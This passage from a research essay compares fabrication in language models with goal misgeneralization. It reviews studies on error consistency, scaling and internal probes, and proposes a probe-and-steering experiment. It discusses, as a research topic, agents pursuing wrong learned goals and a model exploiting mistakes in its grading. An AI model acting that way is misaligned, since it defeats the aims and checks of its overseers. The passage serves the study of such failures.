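The proposed contrast therefore holds for birthdays and other arbitrary facts, but not for all fabrication. The shared-pattern account fits this result best, since stereotyped errors extend a pattern, unlike invented birthdays. The support is only moderate, because a model may repeat an error after memorizing a false statement, and an agent in a new maze is not in quite the same position as a model asked the same question twice. Even equal stability wouldn't establish a common mechanism, because many unrelated processes give the same result every time.

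### Do the failures rise and fall together?

No published study appears to have measured fabrication and goal misgeneralization in the same set of models, or at successive stages of one model's training. The prediction that they rise and fall together is therefore untested.

*The Hot Mess of AI* comes closest, because it applies one measure to several kinds of error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

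error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. On a four-option question scored by squared error, a model that always picks the same wrong option has a bias² of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that picks the right option half the time and the same wrong option the other half has a bias² and a variance of 0.5 each, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

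"The Hot Mess of AI" tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen 3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about risky AI behaviour. In all three areas, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As the Qwen models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

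Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong objective, and they expect failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents. But a model that always gives the same wrong birthday also has high bias, and nobody would say it has a wrong goal. Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so two kinds of error could both become more incoherent while one grew rarer and the other more common. The shared trend across knowledge and safety questions shows that long reasoning adds randomness to both, which all three accounts allow.

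Comparing separate studies is no substitute for testing both failures in a single experiment. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, while self-consistent errors, the most goal-like fabrications, stayed level or rose slightly. Mishra and colleagues found that larger Qwen models were less likely to learn the shortcut of choosing option A. Together, these results suggest that goal-like fabrications and a learned shortcut can respond differently to model size. But the two teams used different questions, and Tan's team tested models as released while Mishra's trained them on a deliberately ambiguous reward.

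A direct study would need many models and a separate measure of general ability, since better models tend to make fewer errors of every kind. Ten models would probably be too few, because the correlation between the two failures, after controlling for general ability, would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Saved copies from different stages of one model's training would be easier to obtain, but neighbouring copies are so similar that they provide little independent evidence.

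### Better knowledge, worse outcomes

A fabrication caused by a missing fact should disappear when the model learns the fact. A wrong goal might instead become more harmful as the system learns more. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue for this possibility in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, using the example of an agent with two learned parts. The agent uses one part to predict the outcomes of possible plans and the other to predict how much reward those outcomes would bring.

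Improving an agent's predictions of what its actions will do makes it more competent, so it should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the agent systematically values the wrong outcome, better predictions also help it reach that outcome. Suppose an agent in CoinRun has learned to value the wall, and predicts its own jumps so badly that it reaches the wall in 40% of levels. If better predictions raise this to 95%, it reaches the wrong place more than twice as often, although its goal hasn't changed.

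This conclusion comes from reasoning rather than measurement, and it assumes the model has already learned a wrong goal. Better knowledge might also make learning one less likely. If the chance of learning a wrong goal fell from 20% to 10% while the chance of achieving it rose from 30% to 90%, the overall chance of the model learning and achieving a wrong goal would rise from 6% to 9%. If the chance of learning one fell to 5%, the overall chance would drop to 4.5%. Results from Mishra and colleagues' larger models suggest such a fall, but only for one simple shortcut.

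The two parts may also be hard to separate in a language model, because it learns about the world and about what people want from the same text. Ngo and colleagues expect a model trained on human feedback to benefit from information about what people want and about the limits of its own knowledge, the latter of which would help it give well-calibrated answers. They also expect such information to help a model exploit mistakes in its grading. The same advance could therefore reduce fabrication and worsen other behaviour.

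The planning agents in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* appear to be an exception, because correcting their beliefs also corrects their targets. In Ngo and colleagues' example, the agent can have perfect beliefs about the world and still value outcomes wrongly.

Measured fabrication mostly falls as open models get larger. Chakrabarti had Qwen 3 models write long factual replies and checked each claim against the web. At the start of a reply, an estimated 63% of claims were unsupported for the model with 0.6 billion weights, compared with 11% for the one with 32 billion. The share grew over the course of the reply, by 14% of its starting value in the small model and 153% in the large one.

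Chakrabarti concludes from this growth that bigger models are less reliable. The figures don't support that as a general statement, because the larger model was more accurate throughout. They imply that by the end of a reply, about 28% of the larger model's claims were unsupported, compared with about 72% of the small model's. But the larger model did lose more of its initial accuracy, and one false claim raised the risk of another by a larger factor in bigger models (1.71 times at 8 billion weights, compared with 1.08 at 0.6 billion).

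Trends in fabrication rates among commercial chat models are harder to interpret, because the rate depends on both what a model knows and how readily it abstains, as GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA showed. A new version can therefore fabricate less because it abstains more often, even if it knows no more than the previous one.

The evidence that open models are fabricating less is fairly strong, at least for errors that vary between attempts. No comparable measurements over time exist for goal misgeneralization, so the predicted divergence between the two trends remains a hypothesis. If researchers did observe it, it would count against the simplest one-mechanism account, but the shared-pattern account could easily explain it.

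### Would a probe for unfamiliar facts detect an ambiguous goal?

Language models have internal signals for unknown names, and others for questions that lack a necessary detail. Researchers have not reported whether a probe trained on the signals for unknown names also responds when a model's own goal is ambiguous. The closest research is on the broader question of whether internal activity can predict a model's mistakes after a distribution shift.

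In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B. In one, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier research had worked out the steps a model uses to solve this task, and the team located the activity inside the model that carries an intermediate result.

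A method called *counterfactual simulation* then copied the intermediate result from a new prompt into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the model now gave those prompts the same answer it had given the new one, that answer probably came from its usual way of solving the task. If not, something irrelevant in the new prompt had probably influenced the answer, and counterfactual simulation predicted an error.

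On familiar prompts about prices, an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt predicted correctness with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When the researchers changed the currency format, the ordinary probe's score fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation's fell to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts tested, which included typing errors, other languages and reworded prompts.

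This is good evidence that activity the model uses is a better guide under distribution shift than activity that merely accompanies correct answers. It also weakens the proposed test of a common mechanism. If a new currency format can make a probe fail, a probe trained on trivia questions might miss an ambiguous goal in a game just because games look different from questions, even if the model has one signal for both.

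Counterfactual simulation would have a different problem with goal misgeneralization, because it tests whether a model is still using the method that worked before, and an agent with a wrong goal still is. If researchers believed the CoinRun agent's method was "move right", the agent would pass the test and they would wrongly predict success. To get a useful warning, they would have to specify that the agent should be tracking the coin.

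### An experiment in one model

An experiment could induce both failures in a single language model under controlled conditions. A model with about 8 billion weights would be sufficient, since researchers have found signals for unknown names and unclear questions in models of roughly that size.

The experimenters would first train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish known names from unknown ones, using questions that differ only in the name. They would then test it on topics left out of its training, to make sure it detects more than, say, unfamiliar athletes.

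Next, the experimenters would use reinforcement learning to teach the model 20 short text games. The prompt would tell the model only to find the target, and would let it ask which object is wanted. In ten ambiguous games, the target would always have two features, such as being red and being in the last room. In the other ten, training would separate the features, so that the reward showed which one mattered. The experimenters would then freeze the model and test it on three kinds of level from the ambiguous games: familiar levels, levels that separate the two features, and levels with a harmless novelty, such as a new type of floor.

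The levels with a harmless change, such as a new floor, are essential because the probe might respond to anything new. Suppose its average output is 0.20 on familiar levels, 0.40 on levels with a new floor and 0.45 on levels where the features separate. Only 0.05 of the rise could then reflect the goal. Training a second copy of the model with the ambiguous and unambiguous games swapped would show whether some games produce higher readings regardless of ambiguity. The experimenters should also confirm that the model can reach the intended target when the prompt names it, since they might otherwise be measuring a failure of capability.

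They would also train a second probe directly on ambiguity about goals, using some of the games, and test it on the rest. Without the second probe, a negative result from the first would be hard to interpret, because the first probe might have failed to transfer or there might have been nothing to detect.

Finally, they would steer the model along the direction that the first probe found. Under the one-mechanism account, strengthening this direction should make the model abstain on unknown names and ask about the target in ambiguous games. Weakening it should make the model fabricate more and ask less. The unambiguous games and questions about known names are controls. If the model starts asking or abstaining there too, steering has probably reduced its general willingness to comply, and over-compliance would also explain the results.

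| First probe detects ambiguous goals | Second probe does | Steering changes both failures | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | At least part of the mechanism is shared |
| Yes | Yes | No | A common signal exists, but the failures don't both depend on it |
| No | Yes | No | The signals are separate |
| No | No | No | The model has no detectable doubt about its goal |

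The experimenters would need to repeat the training with several random seeds, because different copies may learn different goals. Separate signals would rule out the simplest one-mechanism account but would not decide between the other two. To decide between those, the experimenters could vary the training, for instance by rewarding the model for asking in some of the ambiguous games, and see whether it also began to abstain on unfamiliar names.
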